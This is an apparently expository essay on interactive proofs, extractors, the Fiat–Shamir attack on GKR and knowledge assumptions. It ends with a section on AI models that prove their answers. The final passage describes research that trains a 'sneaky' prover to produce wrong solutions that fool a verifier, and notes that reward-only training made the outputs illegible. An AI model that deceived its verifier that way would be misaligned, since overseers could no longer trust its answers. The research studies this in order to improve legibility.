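An extractor for Kilian's protocol runs the prover until it sends the root, then repeatedly rewinds it to that point and asks about different clauses. The prover cannot feasibly open one position in two ways, so the answers form a single consistent list of values. Goldreich notes that long proofs of this type are themselves witnesses. The extractor may have to collect a trillion values, although a verifier sees only a few thousand. Micali's version uses a single message, so the extractor cannot ask another question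 after the root, and extracting a witness may require an assumption about knowledge.

An attacker in a payment network also sees other people's proofs and may try to alter one and submit the result as its own. In *Sumcheck-based zkSNARKs are Non-Malleable*, Faonio and Russo (2026) therefore study a stronger condition, which requires that anyone who produces a valid proof possess a witness, even after seeing simulated proofs of possibly false statements. They consider this condition essential for using short arguments securely in distributed systems.

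### Deciding without finding

A prover might be able to tell true statements from false ones without being able to find witnesses. For many problems this cannot happen, because the ability to decide is enough to find a witness. Suppose a machine can decide whether a formula can be satisfied. To find a witness for a satisfiable formula, you set the first variable to true and ask the machine whether the rest can still be satisfied. If not, you set it to false. You then do the same for each remaining variable, so a formula with 100 variables takes about 100 questions.

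Composite numbers seem to be an exception, but only if the witness has to be a factor. A base for which N fails Fermat's test also proves that N is composite, and such a base is usually easy to find. Bellare and Goldwasser showed in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (1994) that, under a certain assumption, there are sets in NP for which a machine that decides every instance correctly does not make it feasible to find a witness, whatever kind of witness one accepts.

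Their assumption is that some problem has witnesses that a machine can check in double exponential time, but no machine can solve the problem in that time. Double exponential time allows up to $2^{c \cdot 2^n}$ steps for an input of length n, where c is some constant. The assumption is unproven, and it implies that P and NP differ.

The proof can use a set with very few candidates. Only strings of 1s with length 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling each time, can belong to it, and the string of $2^n$ ones represents the nth instance of the hard problem. Suppose a program finds a witness for the string of length 1,024 by querying the deciding machine about strings of up to $1{,}024^2 = 2^{20}$ symbols. Only 20 of those strings have an answer that isn't obvious, so the program could instead try all $2^{20}$ combinations of answers without the machine and check each witness it gets. The number of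 combinations is the square of the input length, so the whole search takes polynomial time. The hard problem would then be easy, which contradicts the assumption.

Bellare and Goldwasser also asked how much computing power a prover needs to convince someone. In a competitive proof system, the honest prover runs in probabilistic polynomial time but can query a machine that decides membership in the set. The 1985 protocol for non-squares is competitive. When the verifier sends 9 or 45, the prover queries the machine to find out whether the number is a square modulo 91, which reveals how the verifier's coin landed. The prover doesn't need the square roots or the factors of 91.

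Under a similar assumption that allows for coin tosses, some sets in NP have no competitive proof system. If they had one, the verifier could run the prover's program with every combination of answers from the deciding machine. The right combination would convince it of a true statement, and soundness would prevent any combination from convincing it of a false one, apart from small errors that repetition can reduce. The verifier could then decide membership alone, which the assumption rules out. A machine that always decides correctly which of these statements are true may therefore have no feasible way to prove them to a sceptic.

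### More time instead of a secret

Another kind of prover has more time than the verifier, but no secret and no special machine. In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum presented a protocol, usually called GKR, for such provers. A customer could use it to check a cloud company's large calculation without repeating it. Both parties know the program and the input.

The main tool is a way to check a long sum. Let $g(x,y) = xy + 2x + 3y$, with all arithmetic modulo 101, and suppose the prover claims to know the sum of g over the four cases in which x and y are 0 or 1. The correct sum is 0 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 11. The prover adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the resulting line:

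$$g(X,0)+g(X,1) = 5X+3.$$

The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11. It then picks a random number modulo 101, say 10, and substitutes it for x. The line's value there is 53, so the prover must show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 53. The prover sends the line 13y + 20, and the verifier checks that 20 + 33 = 53. Finally, the verifier picks a random value for y and evaluates g itself.

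If the prover had claimed 12, it would have needed a different line, such as 6X + 3. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so for at least 100 of the 101 possible values of x, the prover is left with another false claim. At x = 10, it would have to defend 63 instead of 53. The total chance that the verifier accepts the original false claim is at most 2/101. With 20 variables, the sum has about a million terms, but the verifier needs only 20 rounds and one evaluation of g.

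GKR arranges a calculation in layers of additions and multiplications. A sum of this kind turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) gives the error as

$$O\!\left(\frac{D \log S}{|\mathbb{F}|}\right),$$

where D is the number of layers, S the number of operations and $|\mathbb{F}|$ the number of values available to the arithmetic. For 100 layers, a billion operations and about $2^{61}$ values, the fraction is roughly $10^{-15}$. The bound holds against provers with unlimited power, so GKR is a proof and not merely an argument.

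As in the simulation argument for private inputs, the verifier could run the bounded prover's program itself, since everything GKR proves belongs to BPP. The prover is still useful here because it can save the verifier work. If the calculation takes $n^3$ steps and n is a million, the prover does about $10^{18}$ steps, while the verifier's work can stay close to n, apart from factors that grow slowly with the size of the calculation and some additional work for each layer. Both workloads are polynomial. A bounded prover therefore needs a private input, or a program that the verifier lacks, only if the prover and verifier have about the same amount of time.

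In GKR, the verifier's acceptance gives little evidence about what the prover knows. The prover may have done the calculation, found a shortcut, or passed on messages from someone else who did the work.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) extends delegation to calculations with rounding. In its two-message version, communication grows polynomially with the number of layers, the precision and the logarithm of the calculation's size. The verifier's time grows in the same way, and also linearly with the number of inputs. Compressing the conversation to two messages turns the proof into an argument, because the compression relies on encryption to hide the verifier's questions from the prover.

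### When the verifier already knows the reply

A verifier who can predict every correct reply learns nothing from the reply's content, but can still learn something about the prover from the prover's ability to send it. In the earlier example, Schnorr's card has the public value 13 and the secret exponent 7. The verifier picks a random exponent, say 4, sends $2^4 = 16$, and computes the reply it expects, $13^4$, which leaves 18 modulo 23. The card computes $16^7$ and also gets 18, since both numbers equal $2^{28}$ modulo 23.

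This shows that the card can perform a particular calculation. To be an argument of knowledge, the test would also need an extractor that recovers the 7 from a card that only gives such replies, and nobody has one that works in general.

*Predictable Arguments of Knowledge* (Faonio, Nielsen and Venturi, 2017) requires such an extractor. Its condition resembles the second form of Bellare and Goldreich's definition but applies only to bounded provers.

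"Predictable Arguments of Knowledge" proved that every predictable argument of knowledge can be reduced to one question and a one-bit reply. To remove the extra rounds, the verifier stops at a random round and asks for all the replies up to that point, and the parties repeat this in parallel. To shorten the reply, the verifier also sends a random string that selects some of the reply's bits, and the prover returns only their parity. For example, if the reply is 1011 and the string is 0110, the string selects the second and third bits, 0 and 1, and the prover returns 1. By a theorem of Goldreich and Levin, an extractor can reconstruct the full reply from a prover who predicts such parities noticeably better than chance. A prover who guesses the bit still passes half the time, so the verifier has to repeat the test.

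These arguments are equivalent to extractable witness encryption, in which the sender encrypts a message with a statement instead of a key, and anyone with a witness for the statement can decrypt it. To turn the encryption scheme into an argument, the verifier encrypts a random bit and asks the prover to return it. An argument with a one-bit reply can also be turned into an encryption scheme. The sender adds the predicted reply to a one-bit message modulo 2 and sends the result along with the question. A recipient with a witness works out the reply and subtracts it to recover the message.

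It is doubtful that such schemes exist for every problem in NP. Suppose someone who knows a witness puts it into a program that answers the verifier's questions, then scrambles the code so that nobody can recover the witness. A prover who receives this program can answer every question correctly, but an extractor cannot get a witness from it. Garg and colleagues showed in 2014 that if a certain conjectured scrambling method exists, extractable witness encryption is impossible for some NP problem when provers may hold arbitrary private inputs. Faonio and colleagues avoid this impossibility by restricting the problems or the private inputs. If they require only that bounded provers cannot convince the verifier of false statements, and not that a witness can be extracted, ordinary witness encryption is enough.

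### Proving false statements in 2025

Predictable arguments depend on questions that the verifier prepares in secret. In many other protocols, including Schnorr's and GKR, the verifier's questions are random numbers. A method published by Fiat and Shamir in 1986 lets the prover generate these questions itself. The prover hashes all the messages so far and uses the output as the next question. Thousands of people can then check the same proof without talking to the prover.

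Using a hash to choose the questions weakens even a proof that was sound against unlimited provers, because a cheat can try different opening messages until the hash gives a question they can answer. Twenty coin tosses may be enough to stop an impostor at a card reader, but a computer can quickly try the million or so openings needed to find one that works. Designers therefore use much larger sets of possible questions.

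Pointcheval and Stern proved in 1996 that the method is sound if the hash function behaves like a random table, known as a random oracle. A real hash function is a short program, and cryptographers had constructed protocols that break when any such program replaces the table. Those protocols looked artificial, but in 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov described an attack on a popular type of argument that combines GKR with a commitment to the prover's secret input.

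For example, suppose a program outputs two numbers modulo 101, and the prover claims that it outputs (0, 0) for some secret input. The verifier treats the two outputs as the values of a line at 0 and 1, and checks the line at one random point. If both outputs are 0, the line is 0 everywhere. Any other pair gives a line that is 0 at no more than one point, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1/101.

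With the Fiat–Shamir method, t is the hash of the prover's commitment and other data that the program can also compute. The attacker writes a program that takes the secret input, computes the commitment and the hash, and outputs (t, t − 1). These two numbers are never both 0, so the claim is false for every input. But the line through them is t − X, which is 0 at X = t, the point the verifier checks. After that, the prover can follow the protocol honestly, because everything else it has to show is true.

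For every hash function, the attackers construct a program for which the verifier accepts a false statement. In a stronger version, they start from any program and any desired output, and write a second program that computes the same function but for which the verifier accepts a proof of that output. Testing a program's outputs therefore cannot rule out the attack.

The original interactive protocol remains sound because a real verifier picks t only after the prover has committed to its input. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves soundness for random questions and does not analyze the Fiat–Shamir step. The theorem about random oracles also still holds, because it assumes that the program cannot compute the hash. The attack does not affect Schnorr's signatures, because they concern one fixed equation rather than a program the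 prover chooses.

Opinions differ on how dangerous the attack is in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it exciting in theory, but describes the circumstances as "still highly contrived" and predicts no real-world attacks from it. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, find it particularly alarming because some blockchain networks use systems of this type. An attacker must be able to influence the program, so the worry seems most justified for systems that accept programs from strangers.

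Known failures in working systems have had a simpler cause, namely coding errors. Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that researchers at the security firm OtterSec disclosed mistakes in six systems, including Jolt, Nexus and Ceno, between late 2025 and early 2026. The implementations did not properly tie the prover's claims to the hashed conversation, which can let a prover adjust a claim after learning the question.

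### Attempts at a repair

The attackers suggested allowing only programs too simple to compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev think this is impractical, because hash functions are designed to be fast and proof systems have to handle large programs. They propose adding a puzzle instead. The prover hashes its commitment to get the puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the commitment together with the solution to get the verifier's question. The proof includes the solution, so the verifier only has to check it.

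A malicious program can now predict the question only by solving the puzzle during its own run, and the designers make the puzzle require more computation than the program's size allows. The prover cannot supply the solution as part of the secret input, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input. A Bitcoin-style puzzle would be unsuitable, because a single guess has a small but real chance of solving it.

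Their security proof covers only protocols with three messages. They left longer ones such as GKR for later work, although they explain how the puzzle blocks the known attack on GKR. The proof gives the program access to the hash function, as in the attack, but treats the function as a random table, so it does not rule out attacks that exploit the code of a particular hash function.

In August 2026 another preprint extended the attack to variants of two other proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. It also proposed a fix for cases in which a program generates the statement to be proved. Deriving the first question from the finished statement instead of the program restores the soundness of the underlying protocol.

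Other researchers have looked for hash functions and protocols that they can prove secure without a random oracle. Ganesh and Weiss (2026), in *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs*, do this for a class of Kilian-style protocols, using commitments with special properties. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attackers limited to a very simple kind of circuit. Even in this setting, assuming suitable hash functions exist, they found an argument that becomes unsound with every hash function such circuits can compute. According to *The Last Challenge Attack*, nobody has a general security proof for the Fiat–Shamir method without the random oracle model.

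## When a prover's knowledge cannot be extracted (1991–2026)

With the Fiat–Shamir method, a prover publishes a single message and receives no questions. An extractor can still rewind the prover by playing the part of the hash function. It resets the prover to the point where the prover hashed its opening message, then returns a different value, so the prover has to answer a second question. This works well for one proof at a time but can take far too long for many.

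*Communication-Efficient Non-interactive Proofs of Knowledge with Online Extractors* (Fischlin, 2005) gives an example based on ElGamal encryption. The sender of an ElGamal message picks a secret random exponent r, and anyone who has r can read the message. Suppose every sender must attach a Fiat–Shamir proof that it knows r. A decryption service should then be of no use to an attacker, who could already read any message they submit. To prove this, a cryptographer would replace the service with an extractor that recovers r from each proof without the decryption key.

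The attacker can defeat this plan by preparing many proofs and submitting them in reverse order. For the first request, the extractor rewinds to the last proof and replays the attacker once. For the second, it rewinds to an earlier point. During that replay, the attacker prepares and submits a new last proof, which requires another replay. The number of replays doubles with each request, so the 40th alone takes $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion.

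### Watching the prover's hash queries

Fischlin's own scheme needs no rewinding. The prover prepares opening messages for ten runs of a protocol such as Schnorr's. For each run it tries the challenges 0, 1, 2 and so on, computes the answer to each, and hashes the challenge and answer together with the statement and all ten opening messages. It stops when the hash is 0, which takes about 512 attempts if hashes are nine bits long. If none of 4,096 attempts gives 0, it uses the one with the smallest hash. The published proof contains one challenge and one answer for each run, and the verifier checks that the answers are valid and that the ten hashes add up to at most 10.

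A prover with only one answer for each run would almost certainly exceed that limit. So a prover that convinces the verifier has almost certainly hashed two answers to the same opening message, and an extractor that sees its hash queries can compute the secret from those two answers. For a prover that makes $Q$ queries, Fischlin puts the chance that the proof is valid but the extractor fails at about $Q \cdot 2^{-70}$.

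The verifier sees only the published answers, so it cannot do the same calculation. Fischlin also proved that the prover must make more than a very small number of hash queries if the extractor can only observe them and cannot choose the hash values. If so few were enough, a prover could guess which queries the verifier would repeat when checking the proof, and make only those. The extractor would then need only queries that anyone can reproduce from the proof, so anyone could compute the secret from the proof.

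All this assumes a random oracle. A prover can compute a real hash function internally, so an extractor would need access to the prover's computation to obtain the same list of queries.

### Assuming that an extractor exists

An extractor can also read the prover's program, as Barak and Lindell's does when it fakes a proof that the prover checks. But the early techniques of this kind needed several rounds of interaction, as Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues point out in *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions* (2016), so they did not help with a prover that sends only one message. Damgård took a different approach in 1991 by assuming that an extractor exists.

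Take the powers of 2 modulo 23 again. Someone picks a secret exponent a, say 3, and announces 2 and $2^3 = 8$. You have to output two numbers C and Y such that Y is $C^3$, without being told the 3. The obvious way is to pick an exponent of your own, say 7, and raise both announced numbers to that power. Modulo 23, $2^7$ is 13 and $8^7$ is 12, and sure enough $13^3$ is also 12. Damgård's assumption is that for large numbers this is essentially the only feasible way, so that anyone who outputs such a pair must know the exponent of C. Bellare and Palacio, in *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, put it roughly as follows:

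> For every efficient program A that receives $g$ and $g^a$ and outputs a pair $(C, C^a)$, there is an efficient program Ā that receives the same input and outputs a number c with $g^c = C$.

The extractor Ā may depend on A, but the assumption doesn't say how to build it.

This makes the assumption hard to test. Anyone with a fast factoring program can refute the claim that factoring is hard by running the program. Refuting the knowledge-of-exponent assumption requires finding a program A and showing that none of the infinitely many possible extractors works for it. Bellare and Palacio nevertheless refuted a variant that Hada and Tanaka had used to build a zero-knowledge argument with only three messages.

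In the variant, the program receives $g$, $g^a$, $g^b$ and $g^{ab}$ and outputs a pair $(C, C^b)$. It can produce such a pair by raising $g$ and $g^b$ to some power $c$, or by doing the same with $g^a$ and $g^{ab}$. The variant assumes that these are the only two ways, so an extractor must be able to find a $c$ for which $C$ is either $g^c$ or $(g^a)^c$.

It overlooks that a program can multiply its inputs together. Let the four inputs be 2, 13, 8 and 12, which correspond to a = 7 and b = 3. The product of the first two is 26, which is 3 modulo 23, and the product of the last two is 96, which is 4. Since $3^3 = 27$ is also 4 modulo 23, the pair (3, 4) is valid, and the program has produced it without choosing any exponent.

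That alone doesn't rule out an extractor, but Bellare and Palacio showed that an extractor for this program could be used to compute discrete logarithms. Suppose you want the exponent of 13. You pick b = 3, compute 8 and 12, and give the extractor 2, 13, 8 and 12. If it returns 8, because $2^8$ is 3, you subtract 1 and get 7. If it returns 9, because $13^9$ is 3, you subtract 1 and invert the result modulo 11, which also gives 7. So the variant is false if discrete logarithms are hard, and true if they are easy, because the extractor can then compute the exponent.

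Bellare and Palacio repaired the variant by letting the extractor return two exponents, $c_1$ and $c_2$, with $C = g^{c_1}(g^a)^{c_2}$. In the example both are 1. With this assumption, and after fixing a small bug in the protocol, they recovered Hada and Tanaka's result. They found no weakness in Damgård's original assumption. Hada and Tanaka had missed the two-multiplication trick that broke their variant, so confidence in the repaired version has to rest on nobody having found another attack.

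### What short arguments have to assume

Short arguments seem to need such assumptions. In 2011 Gentry and Wichs studied arguments in which the prover sends one short message after a setup that everyone shares. They called an assumption falsifiable if one can efficiently test whether a given program breaks it. For example, the assumption that factoring is hard is falsifiable because one can give a program products of large primes and check its answers. They showed that, for sufficiently hard problems in NP, no security proof of the usual kind can derive the soundness of such an argument from a falsifiable assumption that is true.

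A security proof of the usual kind describes a program that would break the assumption by using any successful cheat, regardless of how the cheat works inside. Gentry and Wichs considered a cheat with unlimited computing power that outputs false statements with valid proofs. Because the proofs are so short, the cheat can choose them so that no efficient program can distinguish its output from true statements with honest proofs. The program in the security proof would therefore work just as well with an ordinary honest prover, and would break the assumption efficiently without any cheat.

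This result does not apply to knowledge assumptions, because they are not falsifiable, or to Micali's short proofs, because they rely on a random oracle. *Impossibilities in succinct arguments* (Campanelli, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) showed that without a random oracle, such arguments cannot also have a knowledge extractor that treats the prover as a black box.

The 2011 result concerns cheats who may choose the false statement after seeing the setup. According to *Quantum Black-Box Separations* (Alagic, Dachman-Soled and colleagues, 2024), several constructions from that year avoid this result by using a weaker but still meaningful security requirement. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) identifies new barriers to security even against cheats who must choose the statement beforehand, if the shared string is much shorter than the witness.

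### A prover that cannot read its own program

Another weakness of knowledge assumptions is that a prover may have received its program from someone else. A program obfuscator scrambles code without changing what it does. If an indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles one of two programs that have the same length and give the same output on every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one it scrambled.

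*Indistinguishability Obfuscation vs. Auxiliary-Input Extractable Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2013) showed that if indistinguishability obfuscators exist, a strong form of the knowledge-of-exponent assumption is false wherever discrete logarithms are hard. This form requires a single extractor to work for every private input of feasible length that the prover might hold. The extractor sees the private input but must be designed before that input is chosen.

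Their prover is very simple. It treats its private input as a program and runs it on $g$ and $g^a$. The private input is an obfuscated program with a secret key k inside, which does two things:

1. It uses k to turn $g$ and $g^a$ into an exponent c that looks random to anyone without k.
2. It outputs $g^c$ and $(g^a)^c$.

On the input 2 and 8, the program might compute c = 7 and output 13 and 12. It computes an exponent on every run and always outputs a valid pair. The question is whether an extractor can recover the 7 from the scrambled code.

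Suppose an extractor could find the 7. It would also have to find the 7 in a second program that gives the same outputs, because the obfuscator hides the difference between the two. The second program has the pair (13, 12) written into it for the input (2, 8). In place of k it contains a punctured key, which cryptographers know how to make. This key works for every other input and reveals nothing about the exponent for this one. The second program never computes the 7, and even someone who could read it would see nothing to distinguish 13 from a random power of 2. You could therefore use the extractor to compute the logarithm of any number. You would choose a, work out the matching pair, write it into a program like the second one, and run the extractor.

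The same argument works for any one-way function where a program that outputs a value is supposed to know an input that produces it. Bitansky and colleagues note that it also covers short non-interactive arguments of knowledge, since these could be used to build similar functions. When they published, the candidate obfuscators relied on strong assumptions. In 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed an obfuscator from assumptions that cryptographers consider much better founded, so the theorem's condition now looks likely to hold.

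Damgård's original assumption survives because it allows a different extractor for each private input, and an extractor made for one particular obfuscated program can contain an unobfuscated copy of it. Whether the prover knows the exponent therefore depends on whether the extractor must be chosen before the program. Someone who receives only the obfuscated program will probably care more about the version of the assumption that requires this order.

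However, obfuscation does not protect a program against rewinding. If the program played the card's role in Schnorr's protocol, its owner could send it two challenges after the same opening message and compute the secret. The program in the counterexample is safe only because it accepts no challenges and always gives the same pair for the same input. In Fischlin's scheme, the program would have to send its queries to the random oracle, where the extractor could see them.

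The harmful private input is also rather contrived. For example, the theorem doesn't rule out extractors for provers whose private input is just a random string, and many constructions of short arguments need only such extractors.

### When the private input is short

Bitansky and colleagues also built one-way functions with an explicit extractor, the first of their kind, for provers whose private input has a limited length. The prover may still run for any polynomial amount of time.

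They start with a generator that stretches a random string of n bits into 2n bits that look random. A witness for a 2n-bit string y is any program of at most n bits that prints y. Very few strings have a witness. For n = 1,000, there are fewer than $2^{1001}$ such programs but $2^{2000}$ strings. Anyone who could find witnesses for the generator's outputs could therefore distinguish those outputs from random strings, which should be infeasible.

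Now suppose a prover prints y, and its program, private input and coin tosses together take at most n bits. The prover is then a short program that prints y, so the extractor can return the prover's description as the witness. This works even if the program is obfuscated, because the extractor doesn't need to analyze it.

Checking this witness means running the prover again, which may take much longer than the function is allowed to run. Bitansky and colleagues solved this by adding a short proof that the program prints y, like the proofs a cloud company could use to show it has done a long calculation. To get an ordinary one-way function, they then added a second way of computing the function. Part of the input is a string of n bits. If these are all zeros, which almost never happens by chance, the function reads the rest of the input as a value y and a witness for it, checks the witness,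 and outputs y. The extractor uses this second way to construct an input that gives y.

The input the extractor finds may have nothing to do with how the prover arrived at y. A prover might have picked a random string and applied the generator to it, and the extractor would return a description of the prover instead of that string. This satisfies the definition and is enough for the intended applications, including two-message zero-knowledge arguments, but it is a rather odd sense of "knowing" the answer.

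### Quantum provers

Rewinding assumes that you can return a prover to an earlier state. With a conventional computer, you can do this by saving a copy of its memory. A quantum computer's memory can be in a state that nobody can copy, and reading an answer from it usually changes the state. After an extractor reads the answer to the challenge 3, the prover may no longer be able to answer the challenge 8.

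Unruh showed in 2012 that rewinding still works for protocols such as Schnorr's, in which two answers reveal the secret and each challenge has only one correct answer once the prover has sent its opening message. The extractor runs the prover on one challenge, reads the answer, runs the computation backwards, and tries another challenge. Since there is only one correct answer, reading it reveals nothing except that the prover got it right, and this limits the damage to the state. If the prover passes with probability p and there are c possible challenges, the extractor gets two correct answers with probability at least

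$$p\left(p^2-\frac{1}{c}\right),$$

provided that p is above $1/\sqrt{c}$. For a conventional prover the corresponding figure is $p(p - 1/c)$. With many challenges and a prover that passes half the time, the guarantee falls from about 1/4 to about 1/8. The knowledge error rises from $1/c$ to $1/\sqrt{c}$, so a protocol needs challenges twice as long for the same protection. (Schnorr's protocol itself is no use against quantum computers, which can compute discrete logarithms.)

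In 2014 Ambainis, Rosmanis and Unruh showed that a condition of this kind cannot always be dropped. They described a protocol that, when everyone can query a certain black box, is a proof of knowledge against conventional provers but not against quantum ones. The quantum prover holds a state that combines all the members of a very large set. When a challenge arrives, the prover searches the state for a member that answers it and almost certainly finds one. But the search uses up the state, and finding a second member of the same set is infeasible.

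Such a quantum prover can answer any one challenge but never two after the same opening message. Fischlin's scheme and the Fiat–Shamir method can fail for similar reasons. The black box is artificial, so the result does not break any protocol in use. But it undermines the step that Feige and colleagues supplied for Blum's proof. They could assume that a prover able to answer either request could be made to answer both, which may be false for a quantum prover.

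In 2021, Chiesa, Ma, Spooner and Zhandry recovered part of what had been lost. After recording an answer, their extractor repairs the prover's state until the prover is about as likely to succeed as before, without trying to restore the original state. It then asks the next question. It can repeat this often enough to collect the long list of values behind one of Kilian's short arguments. The hash function must also be collapsing, which roughly means that once a quantum computer has fixed the hash of some data, it cannot feasibly detect whether someone has read the data.

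### When there is only one fact

All these extractors have to work for many different statements. For a single fixed statement, showing that an extractor exists would be worthless.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) discussed the same difficulty with hash functions. Some inputs to SHA-1, a widely used hash function, must share an output, so there exists a short program that prints two such inputs, although nobody could write it down in 2007. Researchers in Amsterdam and at Google published a pair in 2017. The claim that no efficient program finds such a pair was therefore false from the start, and people who made it meant that nobody knew of such a program.

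The usual remedy is to define security for a large family of hash functions and pick one at random after the attacker has chosen a program. Rogaway objected that the designers of SHA-1 had not said they picked it that way. He preferred theorems that give an explicit method for converting, for example, any program that forges signatures into one that finds two inputs with the same hash. If nobody can find such inputs, then nobody can forge the signatures. This reasoning does not require assuming that no program for finding them exists.

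The same difficulty applies to extractors, so Feige and colleagues fixed their extractor before the input was chosen. Otherwise, a program with the factors of a 500-digit N written into it would count as an extractor even for a prover that sends no messages. The problem is worse for yes-or-no facts, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" must be right, even if nobody can tell which.

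Writing out the extractor, in the spirit of Rogaway's remedy, helps only if its author doesn't already know what it is meant to extract. Someone who has factored N could hide the factors in the code, perhaps without meaning to. It is safer to fix the extractor first and choose the statements at random afterwards. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption does this by choosing the exponent $a$ at random. If $g$ and $g^a$ were fixed in advance, a prover that used no coin tosses would always output the same pair, and a one-line extractor could print the exponent that produces that pair from $g$ and $g^a$.

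If someone chooses the extractor afterwards, a limit on its length can serve the same purpose, as long as there are enough facts. Suppose a prover has recorded 10,100 coin tosses that nobody else has seen. There are fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ programs of at most 10,000 bits, and each has a $2^{-10{,}100}$ chance of matching all the tosses. The chance that any of them prints the whole record without the prover's help is therefore below $2^{-99}$. If an extractor within that limit gets every toss right, it has almost certainly used the prover.

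The same calculation gives no protection for a single toss, because a short program can easily contain either answer. Evidence that a prover knows one particular fact must therefore come from testing the extractor on other facts. An extractor chosen in advance must recover many of those facts from provers that know them, and fail with provers that do not, before its result for the original fact provides much evidence.

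## AI systems as provers (2018–2026)

The provers in earlier protocols run programs written for the purpose. A neural network instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs score well on examples. People can rarely tell from the parameters whether the next answer will be right. Since 2018, researchers have therefore proposed having these networks prove their answers to a program, another network or a human judge.

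Most of these proposals build on the interactive proofs of 1985 and, like them, are meant to show that an answer is true. If the verifier accepts, the answer should be right, but the verifier may learn little about the system that gave it.

### A greatest common divisor with its proof

Suppose you ask a model for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, and it answers 12. You may know that it gets 99.8% of such questions right, but this could be one of the failures. Now suppose it also sends the numbers 1 and −2. You can check that 12 divides both 84 and 36, and that

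$$84\cdot 1+36\cdot(-2)=12.$$

The greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12, because 12 divides both numbers and any number that divides both also divides 1 × 84 − 2 × 36 = 12, so it cannot be larger than 12. The verifier has to check both that the answer divides the two numbers and that the sum equals the answer. The second check alone would accept 24, since 2 × 84 − 4 × 36 = 24, but 24 does not divide 84. The first check alone would accept 6, which divides both numbers, but no whole numbers in place of 1 and −2 give 6, because the sum is always a multiple of 12.

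Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it can usually do this. Their definition starts from a verifier V that a person has written and proved sound, so that V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever prover it faces. Let μ be the distribution from which the questions x come, and let y be the answer of a model P. The model's verifiability is

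$$\mathrm{ver}(P)=\Pr_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim P(x)}\big[\,V \text{ accepts } y \text{ after questioning } P\,\big],$$

and the model is β-self-proving if this is at least β. Correct answers do not appear in the formula, but they follow from soundness: at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers must be right.

Verifiability is an average over questions, like ordinary accuracy, whereas soundness holds for every question, even if the prover has read V's code. A user needs verifiability to get a proof most of the time and soundness to rely on the particular proof she gets.

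There are two training methods. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate an honest prover's side of conversations that V accepted. This target is a little stricter than necessary, because other answers may also pass V's checks. For 84 and 36, the numbers −2 and 5 would pass the same checks as 1 and −2, but a model that sends them gets no credit if the example has 1 and −2. The model's chance of matching the example is therefore a lower bound on its verifiability.

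The other method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no examples of proofs. The model answers random questions and tries to prove its answers to a copy of V. Whenever V accepts, training makes each message the model sent in that conversation slightly more likely. On average, these adjustments change the parameters in the direction that raises verifiability fastest. A model that never convinces V gets no adjustments, so it makes sense to begin with transcript learning.

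Amit and colleagues tried both on a small, 6.3-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each question was a pair of numbers up to 10,000, and they tested the model on 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
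| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Training with verifier feedback took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for transcript learning. For the last row, the examples also contained the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers. The trained models proved more answers than they could have by only carrying out the steps they had seen, because that would fail on every pair for which Euclid's algorithm needs more steps than the examples showed.

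At the rates in the last row, a user who asks 1,000 questions gets about 960 answers with valid proofs. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so all 960 are right. Of the remaining 40, about 26 are right and 14 wrong, and she can't tell which. The model trained on answers only would give her 998 right answers, but she would not know which two were wrong.

We learn almost nothing about the model from an accepted proof for 84 and 36. It is formally a proof of knowledge, since the model sends the witness, but anyone can compute this witness quickly. The model may have calculated it, memorised it or copied it from a calculator. The 96% is more informative because it comes from many random questions, as in Bellare and Goldreich's tests of ability. The model in the second row gave the right divisor for 98.8% of the pairs but could prove it for only 60.3%, so it often had the answer without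 the witness.

Every task needs its own verifier, and in these experiments each task would also have needed its own model. Training models on whether a program accepts their output has nevertheless spread. Lambert and colleagues introduced one such method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, later in 2024, and it is now common for large language models. Amit and colleagues describe it as an implementation of verifier feedback. However, if the program only compares answers with a key during training, a user of the finished model has no proof to check.

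### Verifiers that learn from examples

For most questions people ask language models, nobody can write a program that checks whether an answer is right. Two projects in 2024 instead trained the verifier along with the prover.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

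They then trained the model against a much smaller verifier, in rounds. At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds to score correct ones above incorrect ones. They then trained the large model in two roles, assigned at random in its prompt. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

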